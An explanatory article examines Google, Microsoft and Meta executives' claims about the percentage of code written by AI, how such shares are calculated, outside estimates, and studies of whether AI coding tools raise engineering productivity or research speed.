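# Big tech CEOs' claims about the share of code written by AI

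## What did the CEOs say, and how have the figures moved since?

Sundar Pichai (2024), chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, made the best-known claim on Alphabet's quarterly earnings call on 29 October 2024. He said that "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI ...". Headlines tend to leave out the engineers' review. Six months later Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, put his own company's figure at 20 to 30 percent. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted that AI able to work as a "mid-level engineer" would probably arrive within the year.

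Such a percentage is easier to interpret if you know how a large company produces code. The company keeps its code in a repository, which also stores the history of every edit. To fix a fault or add a feature, an engineer writes a self-contained edit, called a code change, and submits it for code review, in which another engineer reads it, asks for any corrections and approves it. Once the change has passed review and entered the repository, programmers call the code "checked in".

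Engineers can use AI in this process in two different ways. Code completion suggests the next words or lines while an engineer types, and the engineer accepts or ignores them. A coding agent receives a task in words and then writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, perhaps without anyone typing a line. A company's AI share (the percentage of its code that it attributes to AI, by whatever rule it uses) can include both. So a 30 percent share might mean that engineers use a very good autocomplete, or that they give whole tasks to an agent and check the result.

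### Google: from a quarter to three quarters

Pichai gave his next figure on 24 April 2025, this time in an unscripted answer. Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, had asked where Google used AI most internally and whether it was supplementing the workforce. According to Alphabet's transcript, *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai recalled his earlier number as "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" and said it was "well over 30% now".

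That is a different claim from the one he had made in October, and it can yield a much larger percentage for the same use of AI. Suppose engineers submit ten code changes of a hundred lines each, and in three of them they accept ten lines from an AI tool. AI has then generated 3 percent of the code, but 30 percent of the code, if counted by change, "involves" someone accepting a suggestion.

Pichai presented "more than a quarter" and "well over 30%" as one series, so it is more likely that he spoke loosely than that he switched to a new measure. The formula that Google's engineers had published, which counts characters, is closer to his October wording. Still, nobody outside the company can be sure that the two figures measure the same thing. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported that the number of employees accepting AI-suggested code had passed 30 percent, which would make the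 figure a count of people, but Pichai had not said that.

The next update came on 29 October 2025 from Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer. Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan had asked where the company could still save money, given how fast its spending on data centers was growing. Ashkenazi listed slower growth in headcount and better use of office space, then gave AI coding as an example of productivity, with "now nearly half of all code generated by AI" (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). Without the word "new", which the earlier claim had included, this literally means half of all the code in Google's repository, most of which predates these tools. She must have meant new code, since she credited the figure to Pichai.

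On the next call, in early 2026, she changed her wording again, saying that about half of the company's code was "written by agents, coding agents" and then reviewed by its own engineers (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*). The percentage had hardly changed in a quarter, but the claim was much stronger, because an agent does far more of the work than a completion tool does. It is also hard to take literally. If agents alone wrote half the code, then code completion, which accounted for the earlier figures, must either have fallen to almost nothing in three months or have produced additional code beyond that half. She was probably repeating the autumn figure and describing it in newer terms.

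On 22 April 2026, Pichai raised the figure to nearly 75 percent of all new code, "AI generated and approved by engineers", up from 50 percent the previous fall. He was speaking at Google Cloud Next, Google's yearly conference for cloud customers. He still said that engineers checked the code, although "reviewed and accepted" had become "approved". TechRadar's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026) reported the figure as "around 75%", and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) dropped the "nearly".

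The statements show an uneven rise. Google's AI share rose by somewhat less than 25 points in the year to October 2025, stayed flat over the winter, and then rose by about another 25 points by April. The April jump is quite possibly real, since coding agents improved a great deal in those months, and Pichai told the same audience that Google was moving to "truly agentic workflows", with engineers directing groups of agents. But a change in what Google counts would produce the same jump, and none of the statements came with a definition. There is little doubt that the share has risen, but the exact rate is uncertain because the statements use at least three different wordings.

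After that the number disappeared from Pichai's prepared remarks to investors. A week after the conference, Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, repeated the passage about agentic workflows almost word for word but left out the percentage. In July Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, offered an anecdote instead: a team working on the Chrome browser was "on track" to finish a two-year job of restructuring code in three months, eight times as fast as planned. (That was a projection; the job was not yet done.)

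In October 2026, Pichai explained his silence about the percentage of code written by AI. He said it had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, according to *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026), a report on a Brazilian site that follows Google. Six days later, on Alphabet's third-quarter call of 28 October, he gave figures for both. He said that over the previous few weeks the Chrome, advertising and search teams had delivered 35 percent more code with 30 percent fewer errors, using Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google had released two weeks before the call. These figures come from a Chinese translation of the call on the web portal NetEase, *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (网易, 2026).

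A good reason to retire the old measure is that an AI share cannot go above 100 percent, so once it has reached three quarters, it is less and less useful for judging whether the tools are still improving. But the replacement has weaknesses too. "35 percent more code" still measures quantity, and it covers three teams that Google picked, over a few weeks. Pichai also did not say what counts as an error.

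### Microsoft: "maybe 20%, 30%"

Nadella's figure has a much weaker basis than any of Google's. He gave it on 29 April 2025 at LlamaCon, Meta's conference for developers who build on its Llama models, when Zuckerberg asked him on stage how much of Microsoft's code AI was now writing. Nadella answered that "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos [repositories] today" was "probably" written by software. He was estimating aloud, whereas Pichai had read a prepared sentence to investors. Most headlines left out both "maybe" and "probably".

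News outlets also transcribed the middle of Nadella's sentence in two ways. In one version he said "and some of our projects are probably all written by software", which would mean that AI wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories and probably all of the code in some projects. In the other version the first word is "in", so the 20 to 30 percent applies only to some projects, and the figure for the whole company could be far lower. "And some" and "in some" sound almost the same when spoken quickly, and the grammar is awkward either way. It is safer to credit him with the smaller claim, an estimate for part of Microsoft's work.

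When Nadella referred to "the code that is inside of our repos today," he almost certainly meant recent code, as Zuckerberg's question implied. His statement can't be quite right for all of Microsoft's code, because the company has been accumulating code since 1975 and its AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, went on general sale only in 2022. If a company's code grew by 10 percent a year and AI wrote 30 percent of every addition, AI would have written about 7 percent of the total after three years. For AI's share of all its code to reach 20 or 30 percent in that time, Microsoft would have had to replace or add code at an extraordinary rate.

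He gave more detail about where the tools worked, saying that AI did well in Python and less well in C++. Python is common in data analysis and AI, and there are many public examples of it. A lot of older and lower-level software, including large parts of Microsoft's Windows, is written in C++, where a small mistake in handling memory can crash a machine or open a security hole. A company-wide percentage combines results from both languages, so a company could raise its AI share by starting more Python projects, even if the tools didn't improve.

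About a month before LlamaCon, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had predicted on the podcast *20VC* that AI would generate 95 percent of all code within five years, by 2030. He still saw a role for engineers, who would decide what the software should do but write very little of it line by line. The forecast covers code in general and has more than three years to run. Google's 75 percent makes it look less bold than it did, but Google has its own AI models and tools, so it isn't representative of everyone who writes software.

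Unlike Google, Microsoft has not given regular updates. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Judson Althoff, then the company's chief commercial officer, had told employees that AI was generating 35 percent of the code for new products. This is not evidence of growth from Nadella's 20 or 30 percent, because new products contain no old code and let engineers choose any language, so their AI share would probably be higher even if nothing had changed since April.

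### Who was listening, and what the speakers sell

All of these CEOs run companies with a stake in how much code AI writes. Google sells access to its Gemini models and to coding tools built on them. When Pichai gave the 25 percent figure, he also announced that Gemini was now available in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft owns Copilot and charges developers and companies a subscription for it. Meta gives its Llama models away, but it was trying to win over developers at LlamaCon.

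Pichai made the 75 percent claim in the most openly commercial setting of the group, a pre-recorded video for a conference that drew, by TechRadar's count, around 32,000 people, many of them there to decide what to buy. He introduced it by calling Google "customer zero" for its own technology, meaning that the company uses its products before selling them. In his July 2026 remarks, he combines the sales pitch and the evidence in one paragraph, first giving the number of people who use Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, and then crediting the platform with the Chrome team's speed.

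Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on data centers and other capital goods in 2025, and on the early 2026 call it told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion for the year ahead. Both times Ashkenazi cited the AI share, she was answering an analyst who asked where the savings would come from. Investors can take a rising percentage as a sign that the spending already pays off inside the company, whether or not customers have paid for it yet.

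A chief executive who misleads investors runs a legal risk, which is one reply to skeptics who conclude that the figures are advertising. American securities law forbids false statements about facts that matter to investors, and in March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, fined two investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI. Alphabet opens its calls with a "Safe Harbor" notice, warning that some statements "may be considered forward-looking" and that results may differ. Such notices protect forecasts but not claims about the present, such as Pichai's sentence of October 2024, which began with the word "Today".

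This makes it unlikely that the figures are made up. It does much less to stop a company from choosing a flattering way to count, because a court would first have to decide what "generated by AI" means, and then whether the difference mattered to investors. A company as large as Alphabet could probably defend any figure based on a reasonable counting method.

In July 2022, Google engineers Maxim Tabachnyk and Stoyan Nikolov wrote on the company's research blog that accepted AI suggestions made up 3 percent of new code, measured in characters. In June 2024, Tabachnyk and Satish Chandra reported there that AI was helping to complete 50 percent of characters. Four months later, Pichai gave investors a figure of "more than a quarter", about half what his own staff had already published. This suggests he wasn't looking for the most impressive number available.

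## How is the share of AI-written code counted?

A company calculates its AI share by dividing the code it credits to AI by all the code it is looking at, measuring both in a unit such as characters, lines or whole code changes. Google's engineers published a figure of 50 percent a few months before Pichai told investors "more than a quarter", and the two figures probably had different denominators.

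The unit matters most when a person and an AI tool have worked on the same few lines. Suppose an engineer types the first 20 characters of a line and accepts a suggestion for the other 40. AI wrote two thirds of the characters. A company that counts lines has to decide whether to credit this one to AI, and a company that counts code changes may credit the whole change to AI, as in the earlier example of ten changes. Counting characters avoids these decisions, so characters are the best unit for code completion, though they give a long variable name more weight than a short, clever calculation.

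### Google's formula

Google's engineers count characters, and Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, give the formula. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is the program in which engineers write and test code.) They add up the characters that engineers accept from AI suggestions, the characters they type and the characters they paste from elsewhere. The AI share is then

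accepted ÷ (accepted + typed + pasted).

Pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files don't count, presumably because they mostly move existing code.

The engineers have not always handled pastes this way. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported 3 percent, made up of 2.6 percent from suggestions that completed a single line and 0.6 percent from longer ones, and did not mention pastes. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) left pastes out of the denominator for the June 2024 figure of 50 percent. That figure therefore means that engineers accepted as many characters from AI as they typed by hand, and AI's share of everything that went into the files, including pastes, was smaller.

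Tabachnyk and colleagues calculated that the share for four weeks in March 2025 was 28.7 percent if pastes were counted and 70.6 percent if they were excluded.

These two percentages show how much engineers typed and pasted. Of every 100 characters, 28.7 were accepted from AI. That was 70.6 percent of all accepted and typed characters, which therefore totaled 40.7 (28.7 ÷ 0.706). So engineers typed about 12 characters and pasted about 59.

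The pasted text may be Google's own older code, which a person wrote years ago, or a chatbot's answer, which most people would call AI's work but which is counted as pasted. If chatbot answers make up much of the pasted 59 percent, then 28.7 percent is too low a figure for AI's share. Google also has a feature that uses AI to adapt pasted code to the code around it, and Chandra and Tabachnyk credited about 2 percent of code to it in 2024.

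A measure of who writes the code can reasonably exclude pasted text from the total, since nobody wrote it afresh. But Pichai spoke of "all new code", and pasted blocks are part of the new code that a reviewer has to read, so including them fits his claim better.

Google has not said which rule Pichai uses, but his early figures fit the version that counts pastes. If engineers pasted as much in June 2024 as they did in March 2025, the June figure of 50 percent would have been about 20 percent with pastes counted. The share would then have risen from 20 percent in June 2024 to "more than a quarter" in October, 28.7 percent in March 2025 and "well over 30%" in April. The last increase is steep for a single month, but the March figure covers only code completion, and Google had other AI tools by then. This is an inference from four numbers, one of which depends on the assumption about pasting.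 It can't explain the 75 percent figure from April 2026, when agents were doing much of the coding.

Even for code completion, the formula counts code as it enters the editor, and engineers may change much of it before it reaches the repository. If an engineer accepts 100 characters from AI, deletes 80 of them and types 80 new ones, the formula credits AI with 100 of 180 characters, or 56 percent, although AI wrote only 20 percent of the remaining code.

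The share can also rise even if the AI gets no better at programming. Tabachnyk and colleagues changed how their software stores and reuses suggestions, so that they appeared sooner and stayed steadier as the engineer typed. This raised the AI share by a relative 41 percent, equivalent to a rise from 20 percent to about 28 percent.

### New code and all the code a company holds

McKenna (2024) correctly described Pichai's first claim as being about new code, but the article's headline, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, refers to all of Google's code. The earlier estimate of 7 percent, for a company whose code grows by 10 percent a year, comes from a simple model that also works for other numbers.

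Let a repository grow by a fraction g each year, with nothing deleted, and let AI write a share s of the new code. After t years the repository is (1 + g)^t times its original size, so the original code makes up 1/(1 + g)^t of it and newer code makes up the rest. AI wrote s of that newer part, which means that its share of the whole is

s × (1 − 1/(1 + g)^t).

If a repository grows 20 percent a year and AI writes 30 percent of new code for three years, AI-written code will make up 12.6 percent of the repository. Even if AI wrote 75 percent of new code for a full year, that year's AI code would make up only 12.5 percent of the repository.

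The model also shows what Nadella's claim would require if "inside of our repos" meant all of Microsoft's code. In this model, AI's share of all code can approach its share of new code but never reach it. If AI wrote 30 percent of Microsoft's new code for three years, the repositories would have had to triple in size for AI to have written 20 percent of everything in them, and no rate of growth would have brought that share to 30 percent. If the repositories grew by 20 percent a year, AI would have had to write an average of nearly half of all new code over the three years to reach 20 percent of the total, and those years began before Copilot went on general sale.

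Companies also rewrite old code, which brings AI's share of all code closer to its share of new code. Suppose engineers replace a tenth of the existing code every year, on top of the 20 percent growth, and AI writes 30 percent of the replacements too. (In the formula, the numerator over (1 + g)^t changes from 1 to (1 − r)^t, where r is the fraction replaced each year.) AI's share after three years is then about 17 percent. If they replace a fifth every year, it is 21 percent, just inside Nadella's range. But a company whose customers depend on decades-old programs is unlikely to rewrite its code that fast.

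### Crediting the work of agents

Google's character formula suits an engineer who accepts suggestions, types and pastes code in an editor. A coding agent can write to files directly, so a company needs another way to count the agent's code.

The easiest rule is to credit the agent with every line of any code change it produces, even if an engineer corrects some of the lines before sending the change for review. If an agent writes 200 lines and an engineer rewrites 50 of them, AI wrote 75 percent of the result, but this rule gives 100 percent. A company could count more accurately by logging who made each edit, but some cases would still have no clear answer. For example, instead of rewriting the 50 lines, the engineer might tell the agent exactly what is wrong with them, and the agent would then write new lines based on her idea.

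Volume may distort the figure more than attribution does. Agents are useful for migrations, in which a company moves its code to a new system or a new version of a component, often by making nearly the same edit in thousands of places. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* describes a complex migration that Google's agents and engineers finished six times faster than they could have a year earlier. If a department produces 10,000 lines a month, half of them with AI, and an agent then migrates another 10,000 lines, the AI share rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though nobody has changed how they do the rest of their work. Google's figure rose by the same amount between the autumn of 2025 and April 2026. There is no evidence that migrations caused the increase, but the percentage alone isn't enough to rule them out.

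Tests, which are programs that check whether other programs work, can add volume in the same way. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 61 percent of the developers who used agents had them generate and run tests. An agent can produce many tests, some more useful than others. Still, migrations and tests are real work that the engineers would otherwise have had to do themselves or leave undone.

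### When the share becomes a target

By 2026 companies were also setting goals for AI use. Semafor reported in April that Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by midyear. Jacobs wrote in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google had in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews.

An engineer who knows her manager is watching her AI use can easily raise it. She can ask an agent for a one-line fix that she could have typed faster, or have it write more tests than anyone needs. Neither is dishonest, but both raise the AI share without producing more useful software. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. It is unknown whether, or how much, this has affected Google's or Meta's figures. A target can also work as intended, because some people try a new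 tool only when pushed, and if they keep using it, the higher share is genuine.

Tabachnyk and colleagues, the team behind Google's code completion, set out to raise the AI share while holding the acceptance rate steady, so that they couldn't succeed just by showing engineers more poor suggestions. The acceptance rate rose from 37 percent in June 2024 to 45 percent in March 2025. For agents, a comparable check might be the fraction of their code changes that pass review without major corrections, which Pichai did not report alongside his 75 percent figure.

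### Estimates from outside the companies

Outsiders can't inspect Google's repository, but they can read open-source software. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell AI-written Python functions from human-written ones. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

Most of the human-written examples came from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To get AI examples, the researchers had one language model describe each human-written function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did roughly the same job, so the classifier couldn't rely on what the code was for and had to learn how AI code differs from human code.

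They then ran the classifier on code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, keeping only functions in which a code change had altered more than 80 percent of the lines. They corrected the result because the classifier misses some AI-written code and flags some human-written code. If it flags a fraction d of all functions, and in tests it flags a fraction h of AI-written functions and f of human-written ones, the corrected share is (d − f)/(h − f). For example, if it flags 30 percent of all functions, and in tests it flags 90 percent of AI-written functions and 5 percent of human-written ones, the corrected share is 25/85, or about 29 percent.

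*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), in the version published in *Science*, estimates that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, based on more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers around the world. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an article from the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, dates that figure to the end of 2024 and gives lower figures for other countries, from 24 percent in France to 12 percent in China.

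The estimated AI share of American code starts near zero in 2020 and rises sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. This supports the method, because a gradual change in programming style would not explain the sharp rises. However, the classifier's AI examples came from GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, so it might do worse on code from today's agents.

Daniotti and colleagues called their result "remarkably similar" to the claims from Microsoft and Google. The result makes those claims more believable, since AI was evidently writing a large minority of some code that outsiders could check. But the close match is partly luck. Nadella had said that AI did better in Python than in C++, so a Python-only figure is probably higher than one for all languages. The method could also lower the figure relative to Google's, because the classifier works on whole functions and could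 easily miss a few accepted words inside a human-written one, which Google's formula would count.

Surveys can cover company code, but they rely on what developers remember. In October 2025 Sonar, which sells software for checking code, asked developers what share of the code they had contributed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". The 979 answers averaged 42 percent. The survey included only developers who had used AI at work in the past year. On its website Sonar shortens the finding to "AI accounts for 42% of committed code", which omits that the figure includes AI-assisted code and is based on developers' estimates.

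JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) counts code written entirely by agents separately from code that developers write with AI help. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they said that agents had fully written 47 percent of their code in the previous month, and that they had written 38 percent themselves with some AI help and 27 percent with none.

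Those figures add up to 112 percent because people chose from ranges, such as 1 to 20 percent, and JetBrains used the middle of each range. A developer with 90 percent agent code and 5 percent of each other kind would be counted as 90, 10.5 and 10.5, or 111 in total. If you scale the averages to total 100 percent, agents wrote about 42 percent of the code and AI had some part in 76 percent. So the same answers could support a headline figure close to Sonar's or Google's, depending on whether AI assistance counts.

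The outside estimates also differ on who uses AI most. China came last of the six countries in the GitHub study, but in the JetBrains survey developers in East Asia, including China, were about twice as likely as Europeans to have agents write over 80 percent of their code. China may well have caught up in the eighteen months between the two. Its AI use may also have been higher than the GitHub study found, since many Chinese programmers use a rival site, Gitee, which the study didn't cover.

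Managers give higher figures than developers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey for the software company New Relic of 200 American technology managers, 67 percent of whom said AI accounted for between 51 and 75 percent of their organization's weekly code. The share included code that AI had "significantly refactored" (reorganized without changing what it does), and all the managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for programming.

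We can't tell from any of these numbers whether Google is ahead of other companies or behind them. They differ in what counts as AI's work, and a survey average gives every developer equal weight, however much code each one produces. If one developer produces 9,000 lines, 90 percent of them with AI, and another produces 1,000 lines, 10 percent with AI, their average answer is 50 percent, but AI wrote 82 percent of their combined code. If heavy users of agents produce more code than their colleagues, Google could report 75 percent even if its engineers use AI no more than the developers in JetBrains' survey.

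## Does a higher AI share mean faster work or fewer engineers?

Pichai doesn't treat the AI share as a measure of speed. In mid-2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how worried programmers should be about their jobs. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he answered that around 30 percent of Google's code uses AI suggestions, "or whatever it is", but said the most important metric was how much AI had increased the company's "engineering velocity". Google estimated that increase at 10 percent. Pichai added that this figure and the percentage of code written by AI were "two different things".

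In the interview, he used velocity as another word for productivity but didn't define it further. It could mean code changes per engineer, finished projects or hours saved, and each would give a different number. He said Google tries hard to measure it and finds it difficult. Still, a company that sells AI coding tools has little reason to understate their effect, so the true gain at the time was probably not much higher than 10 percent.

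### Why a large share can save little time

Engineers also decide what a program should do, read old code, track down faults, review each other's work and sit in meetings. Suppose coding takes up a fraction c of the job and AI makes it k times faster. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − c hours for everything else and c/k hours for the coding, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c/k).

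Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose c, the share of the job spent coding, is 30 percent. This figure is only an illustration, since the share varies a great deal between jobs. If coding becomes four times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.29 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the job would be only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70 percent would take as long as before. Pichai's 10 percent speedup would require coding to become about 1.4 times as fast.

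The AI share does not determine k. If AI writes 75 percent of the code, engineers write only a quarter of it, but this makes coding four times as fast only if every line takes equally long to write and engineers can accept AI code without reading it. Code completion often supplies the predictable end of a line, which an engineer would have typed in seconds. If checking and correcting the AI's code takes longer than writing it would have, k is below 1, even if the AI share is high. AI can also save time without writing any code. An engineer who asks AI to find a fault and then types the one-line fix herself may save an afternoon, with an AI share of zero.

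The formula also assumes that the rest of the job doesn't change. If the extra code makes everything else take 10 percent longer, for example because there is more to review, the gain in the first example falls from 29 percent to 18 percent.

### Are engineers faster?

Google has studied this for Transform Code, a tool that lets an engineer select code and describe a small edit in words. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 Google developers who started using it during 2024 with 18,000 who had not by December. They compared changes in each group's work over time so that lasting differences between keen and reluctant users would not distort the result. They estimated that the tool led its users to submit 17.5 percent more code changes a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15.9 to 19.0 percent.

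But the time developers spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size, did not change significantly, so k in the formula was about 1. Developers' searches for information outside the editor became 3.6 percent shorter, which is too little to explain the additional changes. People may also have started using the tool when they moved from planning a project to coding it, and they would then have submitted more changes anyway. Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge that the phase of work could have influenced their result, though they got a similar figure when they left out developers whose coding time had changed a lot.

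The estimate of 17.5 percent more output also looks too large for a tool meant for small edits. Even after later improvements, the average user sent it only 11 prompts a week. Producing 17.5 percent more in a 40-hour week is equivalent to working seven extra hours at the old pace, so each prompt would have had to save about 38 minutes. The tool probably helped, but by less than 17.5 percent.

Daniotti and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their study of Python code on GitHub. They estimated that AI raised programmers' output, measured in contributions to GitHub, by 3.6 percent. Less experienced programmers had a higher share of AI-written code, but the gains went to the experienced ones.

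Skeptics most often cite a trial by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

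That trial is now mostly of historical interest. METR started a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for those 10 and 4 percent less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include a small slowdown, so the trial did not establish statistically whether AI made either group faster.

METR thinks its second trial probably understated the gain, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. The developers' reluctance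 to work without AI shows how much they valued the tools, but it is weaker evidence that the tools saved time, because developers in the first trial had also liked tools that slowed them down.

A participant in the first trial made a similar point in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. The participant accepted that the tools of early 2025 may have slowed the work, but called a slowdown "much much harder to believe now" because newer models needed far less guidance. The participant had also kept large, open-ended tasks out of the trial, although AI might have helped more with those.

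### From more code to more software

A company gains little from faster coding unless it finishes more software. Pass-through is how much of a gain in writing code shows up as finished software. The best evidence on it so far is in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The two economists used records on 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, from Jellyfish, a company that helps other companies track their engineering teams. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists could compare changes at each adopter with changes over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all.

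Assistants such as code completion tools raised the amount of code by 5 to 12 percent, depending on the measure, but most of these gains were not statistically significant. Agents had a clearer effect. Firms that adopted them produced 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more code changes for review.

Finished work hardly rose after firms adopted agents. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that teams marked as complete in Jira, a program for tracking work. Both counts went up slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the data exclude a rise of more than 12 percent. If you take the 30 percent increase in code at face value, finished work rose at most two fifths as much as the code did. Firms might have been taking on bigger tasks instead of more of them, so Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each task would take an engineer. They found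 no sign that the tasks had grown.

They traced the loss to code review. Once firms had agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Here, the rest of the job gets slower as coding gets faster. The AI share of code doesn't measure this slowdown, because a change that took three rounds of review counts the same as one approved in the first round.

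The method depends on early adopters being otherwise similar to late ones. A firm that buys agents just as it begins a big new product might have written more code without them. The method also measures the effect of adoption across a whole firm, including any engineers who don't use the tool, so the gain for a heavy user is probably larger than these averages.

Optimists can fairly reply that these results are early. Agents raised the amount of code much more than assistants did, and they have improved since March 2026, when the data end. Firms also need time to adapt. If reviewers are overloaded, a company can move engineers from coding to review or have AI do a first check. Pichai told Fridman that "the big unlock" would come when agents became more robust, and in October 2026 he reported 35 percent more code for three Google teams, well above his earlier figure of 10 percent. But Chen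 and Stratton found that more code did not bring much more finished software.

### Measuring whole tasks and the pace of research

If agents now do whole tasks, counting tasks makes sense. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October its agents had completed without human help 46 percent of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

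A success rate counts failed attempts, which an AI share leaves out. If an agent spends an hour on a task and the researcher throws the result away, the success rate falls but the AI share doesn't change, because the code never reaches the repository. A success rate also covers work that produces little code, such as monitoring training runs. OpenAI's agents did best at this, with 79 percent success, but an AI share would leave out most of it. It would count the code they wrote to run finished models for users, a task at which they succeeded only 25 percent of the time.

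The 46 percent covers tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it doesn't mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. The researchers may also have become better at choosing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. By September, agents at the company were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI cautions that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to measure but hard to connect to research progress.

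Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this figure that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

In his simplest model, coding takes up half of a researcher's time, and the value of the research is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the amount of other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the value. Amdahl's law limits the same researcher to a speed-up of at most 2, because half the job takes as long as before.

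The two calculations rest on different assumptions about extra code. Under Amdahl's law, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In Kwa's model, more code can partly make up for less of the other work, for instance when a researcher tests ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. If the proportions were fixed, researchers would have no use for eight times the code. So either extra code does substitute for other work, as Kwa thinks, or much of it is worth little.

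Both are probably true to some extent. Kwa himself warns that AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and that people now generate code they would not have bothered to write by hand. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguishes "speed", how much less time tasks take, from "value", how much more useful work people get done. If AI makes a minor task twenty times faster, people do more minor tasks, so the gain in speed overstates the gain in value.

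You can avoid the problem by measuring the final product, which for an AI company is how fast its models improve. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying this, using an index that combines many tests of a model's abilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

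This estimate comes much closer than an AI share to answering how much AI speeds up work, but it is less certain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check the part about AI's role. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative.

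If the estimate is right, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that models improve through both computing power and better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double without extra growth in computing power. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of the work, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find.

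This reasoning applies Amdahl's law in reverse. If AI speeds up only one part of a process, a modest gain in the whole requires a huge gain in that part. Cotra's result depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, her method gives roughly three times the work, before the adjustment for harder ideas. Even that is far above Pichai's 10 percent, though it concerns a different company more than a year later, and that company's staff build the tools and can use the newest models first.

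### Fewer engineers?

How many engineers a company employs depends on how much software it wants as well as how fast they work. If each engineer gets 10 percent more done, a company can produce the same software with 9 percent fewer of them. But if it wants 20 percent more software, it needs 9 percent more engineers. Pichai expected the second case at Google. Right after giving the 10 percent figure, he said that "we plan to hire more engineers next year", because the company could now do more.

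This was a plan, and a few months later Alphabet's chief financial officer listed slower headcount growth among the company's savings. The two statements are compatible, since a workforce can still grow at a slower rate. Pichai also argued that an engineer who became twice as productive would create more. That may be true of Google, which has plenty of money and projects, but it is harder to believe of every employer. If its engineers become twice as productive, a company has to want twice as much software to keep them all.

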